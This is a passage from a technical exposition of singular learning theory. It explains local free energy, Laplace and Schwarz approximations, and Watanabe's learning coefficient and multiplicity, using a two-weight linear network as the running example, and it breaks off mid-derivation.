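# Local free energy of phases and internal model selection within one neural network

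## The loss, the prior and the posterior of a neural network

The local free energy of a region in a neural network's parameter space measures how well the parameters in that region, taken together, account for a set of data. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed with students and collaborators since around 2000. A network can often fit its data in several quite different ways, each in its own region of parameter space. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all these regions, and those with low local free energy tend to get most of it.

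Engineers usually train a neural network by following the loss downhill to one setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a probability distribution over all settings and revises it as examples arrive. Whether the Bayesian account also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds is a central open question, according to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*.

### From a network to a free energy

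The parameter vector w is the list of all d weights and biases in a network. For an input x, the network computes an output f(x, w). Bayesian statistics requires a probability, so the modeller adds an assumption about noise. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, makes the standard assumption for numerical outputs, which is that the observed y equals f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise. The probability density p(y | x, w) then peaks at the network's output and falls as the squared error grows. A classifier does not need a noise assumption because its outputs are already probabilities for the labels.

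The likelihood of w is the probability that the network with parameter w assigns to all n observed outputs, which for independent examples is the product of the n separate probabilities. Taking logarithms, flipping the sign and averaging gives the empirical loss:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The negative log likelihood L_n(w) is the familiar training loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it covers both mean squared error and cross-entropy. The population loss L(w) is the same quantity averaged over the whole data source instead of the n training examples, and for any fixed w, L_n(w) approaches L(w) as n grows. L(w) is never lower than the entropy of the source, which is the noise that no model can predict, and it equals that entropy only if w reproduces the source exactly.

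The running example is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. With weights a and b, it computes f(x) = abx. Suppose the data follow y = cx plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and the inputs have mean square one. Then L(a, b) equals its minimum plus ½(ab − c)².

The prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters, fixed before any data are observed. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood, exp(−n L_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the empirical loss. Rescaling the product so that it integrates to one gives the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after n examples. Because n multiplies the loss in the exponent, a fixed difference in loss has a larger effect on the posterior as n grows. If two parameters have equal prior density and their empirical losses differ by 0.01, the one with the lower loss has 2.7 times the posterior density after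 100 examples and about 22,000 times after 1,000.

The rescaling divides by a constant, the marginal likelihood, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The name "free energy" comes from physics. Watanabe's review matches n L_n(w) to an energy, the posterior to an equilibrium state and the marginal likelihood to the partition function.

Levine interprets the integral as the probability that the model assigns to the sample when the likelihood is averaged over the prior. A low free energy therefore means that the model, including its prior, assigned a high probability to the observed data. No model can do this for every dataset, because the marginal likelihood sums to one over all possible datasets, so a model flexible enough to fit any of them must assign a low probability to each.

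The ratio of the marginal likelihood after n + 1 examples to the one after n is the probability that the current posterior gives to the next example. So F_n is the sum, over the n examples, of minus the log of the probability given to each example by the posterior based on the earlier ones. This sum includes the poor predictions made early, while the posterior is still broad. A model can therefore contain a parameter that fits the data perfectly and still have a high free energy, if the posterior needs many examples to concentrate near that parameter.

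### Why volume counts as well as fit

An integral over the prior depends on how much probability the prior puts on good parameters and on how good those parameters are. A single parameter has no volume, so it contributes nothing to the integral.

Suppose the loss is constant within each of two regions of parameter space. In region A it is 0.02 above the best possible loss, and A holds a tenth of the prior probability. Region B attains the best possible loss but holds only a thousandth of the prior probability. Ignoring the random scatter in L_n and a factor common to both, A contributes 0.1 × exp(−0.02n) to the integral and B contributes 0.001, where n is the number of examples. At n = 100, A's contribution is nearly fourteen times B's, although every parameter in A has a higher loss. The contributions are equal near n = 230, and at n = 500 B's is about 220 times A's. Minus the logarithm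 of each contribution is n times the loss plus a penalty for small volume, so the loss matters more relative to the volume as n grows.

The loss curves upward around a real minimum, so the useful volume depends on n. A parameter keeps most of its weight in the integral only if its excess loss is below about 1/n. Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* illustrates this with a one-parameter model that has two equally good minima, one flatter than the other. If the excess loss is the square of the distance from the first minimum and the fourth power of the distance from the second, then at n = 10,000 the region where it stays below 1/n is 0.02 wide around the first and 0.2 wide around the second. The ratio of these widths grows with n, so the posterior comes to favour the flatter minimum. The learning coefficient, defined in a later section, is the exponent that governs how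 fast the useful volume shrinks as n grows.

### Many parameters for one function

In the abx network, extreme flatness comes from different parameter pairs giving the same function. The pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all give f(x) = 6x, as does every other pair with product 6, so no amount of data can distinguish them. For any nonzero c, the pairs with ab = c form a hyperbola whose two branches lie on opposite sides of the origin.

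The zero function is different. The product ab is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the parameters for this function form two lines that cross at the origin. Away from the origin, only one weight can vary without changing the function. At (3, 0), for example, a can vary but b must stay at 0. At the origin, either weight can vary, but not both at once.

Large networks have many redundancies of this kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. So does reordering the units of a hidden layer, and ten units have 3,628,800 possible orderings. In a transformer's attention layers, a matching change to the key weights cancels the effect of applying an invertible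 matrix to the query weights. Continuous changes such as rescaling extend a single minimum into a connected set, while reorderings typically produce separate copies of it elsewhere in parameter space.

Some redundancy exists only at particular parameters. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) describes a network with one sigmoid unit, γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function with σ(0) = ½. With γ = ½ and δ = 0, the output is ½ for every input, whatever α and β are, because δ = 0 removes the unit's contribution. The parameters α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1 give the same constant function. Statisticians have traditionally wanted models without such duplication, but the paper's theorems link it to a strength. Under mild assumptions, the best-fitting network always captures part of any relationship between input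 and output. For smooth models without the duplication, there are data in which input and output are related but the best fit is a constant.

The redundancy that matters here varies from place to place. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an AXRP podcast interview, the mathematician Murfet grants that rescaling is enough to show that the classical theorems fail for networks, but he considers it a rather boring reason. He is more interested in how different kinds of solution have different amounts of freedom around them.

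### Critical points, and regular and singular models

A critical point is a parameter at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) work out the abx landscape for the target c = 1 in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*. The loss above its floor is ½(1 − ab)². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are −(1 − ab)b and −(1 − ab)a. Both are zero only when ab = 1 or a = b = 0.

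Every point with ab = 1 is a global minimum. A local minimum need only have no nearby parameter with a lower loss. Some nearby parameters may have the same loss, as neighbours along the hyperbola do. The origin is a saddle, which is a critical point with lower losses in some directions and higher losses in others. The excess loss is 0.5 at the origin, about 0.28 at (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.78 at (0.5, −0.5).

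Critical points in networks often come in continuous families, so it helps to treat each family as one object. A critical set is a connected set of critical points that share the same loss. For c = 1, the three critical sets are the origin and the two branches of the hyperbola. The branches are separate because any path between them has to cross an axis, where the excess loss is 0.5. Every point on the axes has this loss, but only the origin is critical, so the other points do not belong to its critical set. For c = 0, the excess loss is ½a²b², and the two axes together form one critical set of global minima.

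Statisticians sort models by whether this kind of thing can happen. The test uses the Fisher information matrix, a d-by-d table that records how fast the model's predicted distribution changes as the parameter moves in each direction. Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, which means that a small step in any direction changes the distribution to first order. All other models are singular. The one-weight model f(x) = wx, with the same noise and inputs as before, is regular: each w gives its own line, and the Fisher matrix is the single number 1. For abx the matrix is

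| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

and its determinant, a²b² − a²b², is zero at every parameter. The step that leaves the distribution unchanged raises a and lowers b in proportion, which is a step along the hyperbola. At the origin all four entries are zero. Watanabe applies the words to a model and a data source together, and requires for regularity that the population loss have a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The abx network is singular on that definition too.

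In a regular model, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around one point, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. For the model abx, the likelihood depends only on the product ab, and the posterior density is approximately proportional to the prior times exp(−(n/2)(ab − ĉ)²), where ĉ is the slope that best fits the data. With c = 1 and many examples, this is a thin ridge along both branches of the hyperbola. More data make the ridge thinner but never shrink it to a point. Its width at (a, b) is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), so it is about 2.8 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (4, ¼). Under a uniform prior, wider stretches of the ridge therefore hold more probability than narrower stretches of the same length.

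Flipping both signs maps one branch onto the other and leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the prior can make their posterior probabilities differ. If the prior has the same symmetry, each branch has posterior probability one half. If the prior is three times as dense on the positive side, the positive branch has probability three quarters, regardless of the number of examples.

That division is easy to work out because the two branches compute the same functions and have the same shape. In larger networks the good solutions can differ in both respects. In the AXRP interview, Murfet sketches an example in a ten-dimensional space. The loss rises in all ten directions around the best minimum, but in only eight around a slightly worse one. It stays level in the other two, which leaves more room around the worse minimum for parameters with nearly the same loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian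 Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls the regions around such solutions phases and treats the competition between them as model selection inside a single network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) likewise describes Bayesian learning as selection between "internal models" as the dataset grows. How does the posterior divide its probability among several good solutions in one network?

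## 1978 to 1997: comparing separate models, then separate minima of one network

Statisticians first worked out how to compare free energies in order to choose among separate models with different numbers of parameters. A polynomial of higher degree always fits a sample at least as well as one of lower degree, so choosing by likelihood alone always favors the highest degree available. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, instead chose the model that is most probable given the data. If the models are equally probable beforehand, this is the model with the lowest free energy.

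### The Laplace approximation and Schwarz's criterion

The integral in the free energy rarely has an exact solution. The Laplace approximation makes it solvable by replacing the loss near its minimum with a quadratic. Let ŵ be the parameter with the lowest empirical loss, and let H be the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss at ŵ. The gradient is zero there, so for nearby parameters

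L_n(w) ≈ L_n(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

When n is large, only parameters within a distance of about 1/√n from ŵ add much to the integral. The prior density hardly changes over so short a distance, so the constant φ(ŵ) can stand in for it. That leaves the integral of a Gaussian bump, which has a standard value:

∫ exp(−(n/2) uᵀHu) du = (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det H

The determinant is the product of the curvatures in d perpendicular directions, so a flatter minimum has a smaller determinant and a larger bump. Taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression gives

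F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − log φ(ŵ) − (d/2) log 2π

Only the first two terms grow with n. Schwarz's criterion keeps only those two, so it selects the model with the lowest nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n. Statisticians now call this the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, and usually multiply it by two.

Take the one-weight model f(x) = wx, for which H is 1, with a uniform prior between −5 and 5. At n = 100 the bump has an effective width of √(2π/100), or about 0.25, in a prior range of width 10. The marginal likelihood is about 0.025 times the best likelihood, so the free energy exceeds nL_n(ŵ) by 3.7. A model with no weight, f(x) = 0, has no such penalty but fits worse if the slope is not zero. Schwarz's criterion selects the model with the weight only if the absolute value of the fitted slope exceeds √(log n / n), which is 0.21 at n = 100 and 0.083 at n = 1,000. An earlier criterion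 by Hirotugu Akaike uses a penalty of 1 per parameter at every sample size, which gives lower thresholds of 0.14 and 0.045. Schwarz noted that his penalty of ½ log n per parameter is larger than Akaike's when there are at least eight examples.

Schwarz proved the result under strict conditions. The observations must be independent and come from an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions. The competing models must be linear slices of one parameter space, and the prior density on each slice must be bounded above and, locally, bounded away from zero. In an exponential family, the second derivatives of the loss form a covariance matrix, which is positive definite, so the likelihood has a single peak. Schwarz bounded this peak above and below with two Gaussian functions, one wider and one narrower. The logarithms of their integrals contain the same (d/2)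 log n term, and the remaining error stays bounded as n grows. Because the prior affects only this error, Schwarz argued that the criterion is also valid outside Bayesian statistics.

### The evidence for a single minimum

The loss of a neural network usually has many minima. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) used the Laplace approximation to estimate each minimum's contribution to the marginal likelihood, which MacKay called the "evidence". If the integrand's peaks around different minima do not overlap, the marginal likelihood is approximately the sum of these contributions. The five-term formula above, evaluated at one minimum, then gives the local free energy of the region around it. This free energy includes the region's prior mass, because φ is still the prior density for the whole network.

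MacKay also corrected for symmetric copies. The h hidden units of a tanh network can be reordered in h! ways without changing its output. Because tanh is an odd function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also changes nothing, which multiplies the number of copies by 2^h. With ten hidden units there are about 3.7 billion copies, and counting them all lowers the free energy by 22. This correction matters when comparing networks with different numbers of hidden units, but it cancels between two ordinary minima of one network because they have equally many copies.

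The term (d/2) log n cancels as well, since every minimum of one network has the same d. For two minima A and B, the difference in local free energy is

F_A − F_B ≈ n[L_n(w_A) − L_n(w_B)] + ½ log(det H_A / det H_B) − log(φ(w_A) / φ(w_B))

Lau and colleagues describe parameter count as a valid measure of complexity for regular models. But all minima of one network have the same parameter count, so only loss, curvature and prior density can distinguish them.

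Suppose that A has a quarter of B's curvature in ten directions, the same curvature in all others, and the same prior density. The curvature term then favours A by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at every sample size. If B's loss is lower by 0.01, B overtakes A at about n = 693. If the two empirical losses are equal, A's advantage stays at 1,024 to 1 as n grows. In the earlier example of a quadratic and a quartic minimum, by contrast, the flatter minimum's advantage kept growing with n. The Laplace formula cannot reproduce that growth because the second derivative at the quartic minimum is zero.

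MacKay reported that the evidence correlated well with performance on new data when the learning model was well matched to the problem. This gives some support for using the evidence to choose solutions, but leaves open whether the Gaussian approximation has the right shape.

### Flat minima and the choice of prior

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber came to a similar preference by counting bits. Many weights at a flat minimum can be given roughly, so it takes a shorter message to describe than a sharp minimum, which requires precise weights. In their 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, they fix a tolerable error and look for a large box in weight space where the error stays below it. The description length is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, up to a constant. Their algorithm adds an approximation of this length to the training error and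 minimises the sum by gradient descent. The longer journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), presents the argument as a Bayesian one that needs neither Gaussian assumptions nor a well-chosen prior.

For a quadratic minimum, this agrees with the Laplace formula. The volume where the excess loss stays below a tolerance t is proportional to t^(d/2) / √det H. Setting t = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives (d/2) log n + ½ log det H plus a constant.

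One of their tests used 200 noisy points in two classes, for which the lowest possible error rate was 9.27 per cent. In ten paired runs, ordinary training exceeded this rate by between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points, while the flat-minimum search exceeded it by at most 0.25. The search also switched off all but one hidden unit. These are good results for a deliberate penalty on sharpness, but they do not show that training without one tends towards flat minima.

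Curvature alone is a flawed measure of simplicity because it depends on the units of the weights. If v = 10w replaces w as the parameter, the second derivative of the loss falls by a factor of 100 although the model is the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) develops this objection for ReLU networks and concludes that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain generalization. The full Laplace formula avoids this problem because the same change of units also divides the prior density by 10, and the increase in −log φ exactly offsets the decrease in ½ log det H.

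Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, made the connection between curvature and prior explicit. A uniform prior over parameters depends on how the modeller happened to parametrize the model. Balasubramanian argued for giving equal weight to distinguishable distributions instead, which leads to Jeffreys' prior. Its density is √det J(w) / V, where J is the Fisher information matrix and V is the integral of √det J over parameter space. With this prior the formula becomes

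F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − ½ log(det J / det H) + log V − (d/2) log 2π

The square root of det J / det H compares the volume of parameters around ŵ that fit the data nearly as well as ŵ does with the volume of those whose distributions are hard to tell apart from the one at ŵ. A large ratio means that many distinguishable distributions fit well, which Balasubramanian calls robustness. If ŵ reproduces the data source exactly, H approaches J as n grows and the ratio approaches one. Two exact regular minima therefore tie under Jeffreys' prior, even if their curvatures differ in the original coordinates. The paper also derives corrections of order 1/n, which involve third and fourth derivatives of the loss.

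Near the end of the paper, Balasubramanian moves from comparing model families to choosing parameters within one family. He expected simpler and more robust peaks of the posterior to dominate when there is little data, and more accurate peaks to take over as the sample grows. He calls such changes phase transitions and treats them separately from Occam's razor between families, but gives no worked example. The robustness term does not grow with n, so, as in the 1,024-to-1 example, a fixed advantage competes with a difference in loss that is multiplied by n.

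### What goes wrong on a network

These formulas all require det H to be positive. In the abx network with target slope c = 1, the Hessian of the population loss equals the Fisher matrix everywhere on the hyperbola ab = 1, so its determinant is zero there. Dividing by √det H then gives the bump an infinite volume and the region a free energy of minus infinity, even though the region's prior mass cannot exceed one.

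For this network, a direct calculation avoids the problem. A uniform prior on the square where a and b both lie between −2 and 2 has density 1/16. At a fixed a, integrating exp(−(n/2)(ab − 1)²) over b gives √(2π/n) / |a|. Integrating that over a, from −2 to −½ and from ½ to 2, gives 2 log 4 times √(2π/n). Ignoring sampling noise and small effects at the edge of the square, the free energy exceeds n times the minimum loss by ½ log n + 0.83. At n = 1,000 the excess is 4.3, while Schwarz's penalty for two parameters is 6.9. The data constrain only the direction across the ridge, and the direction along it contributes a factor that does not depend on n.

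Balasubramanian had anticipated this kind of repair, proposing new coordinates, some of which run along the flat directions, so that the integral over those directions separates from the rest. But the paper leaves specific cases to later work, and the method fails where solution sets cross. With c = 0, the same calculation integrates 1/|a| down to a = 0, which gives infinity. The true integral is finite, so the error comes from treating the crossing as part of a smooth ridge. Watanabe's later theory covers such points, replacing d/2 with the learning coefficient.

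The same failure occurs beyond the small example. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that in feedforward ReLU networks the Hessian of the population loss is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the data source exactly. They also show that when the loss is quadratic in only d′ of the d directions, comparing the low-loss volume with the standard volume t^(d/2) leaves a term ((d − d′)/2) log t. The measured flatness therefore depends on the tolerance t and has no limit as t shrinks. Murfet and colleagues reject the argument that Schwarz's criterion would almost always rule out a deep network because d is so large. They call it a serious mathematical error because the criterion's derivation assumes a regular model. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) gives the same warning for mixture models, hidden Markov models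 and factor analysis.

Practitioners still use the Laplace approximation. *Laplace Redux* (2021) promotes it as a way to estimate a deep network's posterior and evidence with little computation. Its Hessian includes the curvature of both the loss and the log prior. A Gaussian prior can therefore make the determinant positive where the loss alone gives zero, so the calculation returns a finite number. But the approximation is still a Gaussian around one point, and the posterior of the abx network lies along a curve. In tests by Murfet and colleagues on small networks, Laplace approximations had prediction errors at least ten times those of the alternatives. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) suggests that people still use the method because they think nothing else is tractable.

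### Energy and entropy in 2018

The most explicit use of the quadratic formula to explain which minimum a network finds came from Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*. They write the posterior prediction as a sum over minima, each weighted by exp(−nF), where F is an effective free energy per example:

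F = u + (d/n)(h − s)

Here u is the training error, h is a penalty from the prior, and s is an entropy equal to −(1/2d) log det H. Multiplying by n recovers the Laplace formula without the terms that every minimum shares. The ratio d/n acts as a temperature. When there are many parameters and few examples, a wide minimum can outweigh a deeper, narrower one. Schwarz held d fixed as n grew, which makes curvature negligible compared with any difference in loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues let d and n grow in proportion, so curvature still matters.

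They tested the idea on a network with 1,320 parameters, trained to tell airplanes from automobiles in 500 small images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random part of the data, reached minima with higher entropy, averaged over 50 runs, than a version with uncorrelated noise of the same size did. Among solutions that fitted the training images perfectly, those with higher entropy tended to make fewer errors on new images.

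The entropy that Zhang and colleagues measured differed slightly from the one in the formula. About a tenth of the Hessian's eigenvalues were slightly negative, so they discarded every eigenvalue smaller in magnitude than the most negative one. This removed the flattest directions, which make det H zero. They acknowledged that their derivation assumes nonzero eigenvalues, that networks with more parameters than examples may violate this assumption, and that a full account would need the volume of the basin.

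Chen and colleagues accept that energy and entropy compete, but object that Zhang and colleagues misapplied the Laplace approximation, so their version has no theoretical justification. Lau and colleagues grant that the formula works for a very benign kind of degeneracy, but reject it as a general account of networks. This criticism does not invalidate the experimental correlation, but the correlation cannot justify a formula whose curvature term is infinite at the minima in question.

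More recent work on the same theme can avoid the determinant. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) uses the entropy of the weight distribution during training, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) bounds the error of a single parameter drawn from a posterior of the form used here. The bound improves when the prior gives a large total volume to parameters whose training error is similar or lower.

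## 1999 to 2009: a complexity term for degenerate minima

The Laplace formula infers the volume of good parameters from the curvature at a minimum, so it fails where some of the curvature is zero. Sumio Watanabe's solution was to work with the volume itself. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, announced a free energy formula that stays finite at degenerate minima. In its later form it reads

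F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

Here w_0 is a parameter with the lowest population loss, λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity, and R_n is a random term that does not grow with n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives Schwarz's criterion. In a neural network, λ is usually smaller than d/2.

The 1999 theorem was about the average of F_n over datasets, and a journal paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, followed in 2001. The version for a single random dataset came with Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, according to the history in Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*.

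### From volume to free energy

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0) be the excess of the population loss over its minimum, and let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is below a tolerance ε. For small ε, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. If m = 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. In the language of description length, as Lau and colleagues point out, it takes λ more bits to specify a parameter to half the error.

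The two logarithms in the free energy follow from this law in a few lines. Ignore the randomness of the data for now and consider the integral

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

For each w, the exponential exp(−nK(w)) equals the integral of n exp(−nt) over all t above K(w). After a change in the order of integration, each t contributes n exp(−nt) times the prior mass of the parameters with K(w) < t, which is V(t). Substituting s = nt then gives

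Z(n) = ∫ n exp(−nt) V(t) dt = ∫ exp(−s) V(s/n) ds

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Z(n) is therefore an average of the volume at tolerances around 1/n. By the volume law,

V(s/n) ≈ C s^λ n^(−λ) (log n − log s)^(m−1)

Only values of s of order one contribute much, and for these log s is negligible beside log n. The factors that depend on n then come out of the integral:

Z(n) ≈ C Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

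where Γ(λ + 1), the integral of s^λ exp(−s), is a number that does not depend on n. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log Z(n) ≈ λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log(C Γ(λ + 1))

For the one-weight model f(x) = wx, with a uniform prior between −5 and 5 and K = ½(w − w_0)², the volume is √(2ε)/5, so λ = ½, m = 1 and C = √2/5. This gives Z(n) = √(2π/n)/10, which matches the earlier Laplace approximation.

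### Three losses on the unit square

The table shows the calculation for three excess losses in two parameters, with a uniform prior on the unit square. Lau and colleagues use the first two losses to illustrate the learning coefficient.

| Excess loss K | Prior mass where K < ε | λ | m | −log Z at n = 1,000 | −log Z at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
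| w1²w2⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) − √ε | 1/4 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| w1²w2² | √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

For w1² + w2², the good region is a quarter of a disc with radius √ε. This is an ordinary quadratic minimum, and λ equals d/2.

The other two losses are zero along both axes. For w1²w2², K < ε when w1w2 < √ε. If w1 is below √ε, every w2 in the square satisfies this, and this strip has area √ε. If w1 is larger, w2 must be below √ε/w1, and integrating that bound from w1 = √ε to 1 gives √ε log(1/√ε), or ½√ε log(1/ε). The logarithm comes from the long, narrowing arms of the good region along the axes. The same calculation for w1²w2⁴ produces no logarithm because the region around the flatter axis, w2 = 0, is much wider than the one around w1 = 0.

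Between a thousand and a million examples, the penalties grow by 6.9, 1.7 and 2.9. The first two increases are close to λ log 1,000. The third is smaller than ½ log 1,000 (3.5) because the log log n term offsets part of the growth.

### Resolution of singularities

Few losses allow an exact calculation of the volume. For the rest, Watanabe used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities. It applies to any excess loss K that is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. The theorem guarantees new coordinates u, related to the old ones by a map w = g(u), in which K is a product of powers. A finite number of coordinate patches cover the region near the optimal parameters, and in each patch

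K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) · u_2^(2k_2) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = B(u) |u_1^(h_1) · u_2^(h_2) · … · u_d^(h_d)|

The exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers. The Jacobian |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map scales volume, and B(u) is a positive function that affects only the constant C. Outside the optimal set the map is one-to-one, so the new coordinates cover all the volume exactly once.

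Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, extracts λ from these exponents with a zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. This integral becomes infinite as z falls to −λ, because the volume law puts too much prior mass where K is nearly zero. In the new coordinates it splits, up to the factor B(u), into one-dimensional integrals of the form

∫₀¹ u^(2kz + h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1)

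each of which becomes infinite at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). As z decreases from zero, the coordinate with the smallest ratio reaches its infinity first. Hence

λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches

and m is the number of coordinates that attain this value together in one patch, taking the patch where that number is largest. A coordinate with k_j = 0 does not affect the loss and drops out. A large k_j means that the loss is very flat near u_j = 0, which lowers λ. A large h_j means that there is little prior mass near u_j = 0, which raises it.

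Two losses in the table are already products of powers. For w1²w2⁴, both h_j are zero and the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For w1²w2², both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Lin (2010) states the rule for such products in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*.

The sum w1² + w2² needs new coordinates. Setting w1 = u1 and w2 = u1u2 turns it into u1²(1 + u2²), with Jacobian |u1|. The factor 1 + u2² is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents, and the only ratio left is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A second patch with w1 and w2 exchanged covers the vertical direction and gives the same value. Algebraic geometers call this substitution a blow-up because it replaces the origin with a line of slopes u2.

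Watanabe's 2012 paper works through a three-parameter network with K = (w1w2 + w3)² + w1²w2⁴. One of its coordinate patches uses w1 = u1, w2 = u2 and w3 = u1u2(u2u3 − 1). The first bracket becomes u1u2²u3, so K = u1²u2⁴(1 + u3²), and the Jacobian is |u1u2²|. The ratios are 2/2 = 1 for u1 and 3/4 for u2. The other patches give no smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half the d/2 = 3/2 that Schwarz's criterion would use.

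Many different maps g resolve the same loss, but all of them give the same λ and m. A change of units, or any other smooth, invertible change of parameters, also leaves λ and m unchanged. Such a change can stretch a small region only by a bounded factor, which alters C but neither exponent.

Finding a suitable map is the hard part. Hironaka's theorem comes with an algorithm, but Lin reported in 2010 that the available software could not handle statistical problems as large as his. Researchers have therefore worked out λ for one family of models at a time, often with shortcuts. If K is a sum of two functions of separate parameters, their values of λ add, and if K is a product of such functions, the smaller value applies. Watanabe's 2024 review lists these rules, and they give all three values in the table.

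### What multiplicity is worth

A multiplicity of m increases Z(n), and therefore the posterior weight, by a factor of (log n)^(m−1). For m = 2, this factor is about 7 at n = 1,000 and 14 at n = 1,000,000, which lowers the free energy by 1.9 and 2.6 respectively. Lowering λ by 1/2 has a much larger effect. It increases Z(n) by a factor of √n, which is about 32 and 1,000 at the same sample sizes. Lin therefore ranks minima by λ first and uses multiplicity only to break ties, where higher multiplicity gives lower free energy.

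The network f(x) = abx shows the effect in a case where the Laplace approach had no answer. For a target slope of c = 1, the excess loss rises quadratically across the hyperbola of optimal parameters, so λ = ½ and m = 1. For c = 0, where the optimal parameters form two crossing lines, the excess loss has the same form as w1²w2², so λ is still ½ but m = 2. With the uniform prior on the square between −2 and 2, the noiseless calculation gives

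Z(n) ≈ √(2π/n) × (log n + 4.04)/16 for c = 0

Z(n) ≈ √(2π/n) × 2.77/16 for c = 1

The value for c = 0 is therefore about four times the other at n = 1,000 and 6.4 times at n = 1,000,000. The ratio is less than log n because the constants also differ. At realistic sample sizes, a constant can matter as much as a log log n term.

The extra weight lies near the origin, where the two lines cross. For c = 0, the central square where a and b are both between −½ and ½ contains one sixteenth of the prior mass. Ignoring sampling noise, it contains about 49 per cent of the posterior mass after 1,000 examples and 69 per cent after a million. This is because there are more near-optimal parameters around the origin than around other points on the two lines, although the origin itself fits no better than they do.

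In this network, m is 2 only when c = 0 and is 1 for any other slope, however small. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) warns that neither λ nor m is a continuous function of the data source, so computing them for an estimated source misses the behaviour near a singularity. A slope of 0.01, for example, is hard to tell from zero until n reaches about 1/c², or 10,000. Until then, Z(n) behaves as if m were 2. After that, the logarithmic factor stops growing and Z(n) follows the formula with m = 1. The exponents therefore describe Z(n) in the limit of large n, and when the source is close to a singular one, it can take many examples before they apply.

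### How the formula survives random data

A learner has the empirical loss L_n, not the population loss L. Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0). At a typical w, K_n(w) differs from K(w) by a random amount of order 1/√n. Noise of this size would hide the excess loss of the parameters that matter, which is only about 1/n.

But the fluctuations shrink near the optimal set. If some parameter reproduces the data source exactly, the variance of the log likelihood ratio between w_0 and w is at most a constant times K(w). This bound can fail for other sources. When it holds, the random part of nK_n(w) is of order √(nK(w)), so where nK(w) is about one, the fluctuation is also about one, however large n is.

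Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, turns this into a proof for the average free energy by trapping it between two noiseless integrals. Let A be the largest value, over all parameters, of the fluctuation in nK_n divided by √(nK). The paper shows that the average of A² stays bounded as n grows. Since A√(nK) is never more than half of nK + A²,

nK_n(w) ≥ ½nK(w) − ½A²

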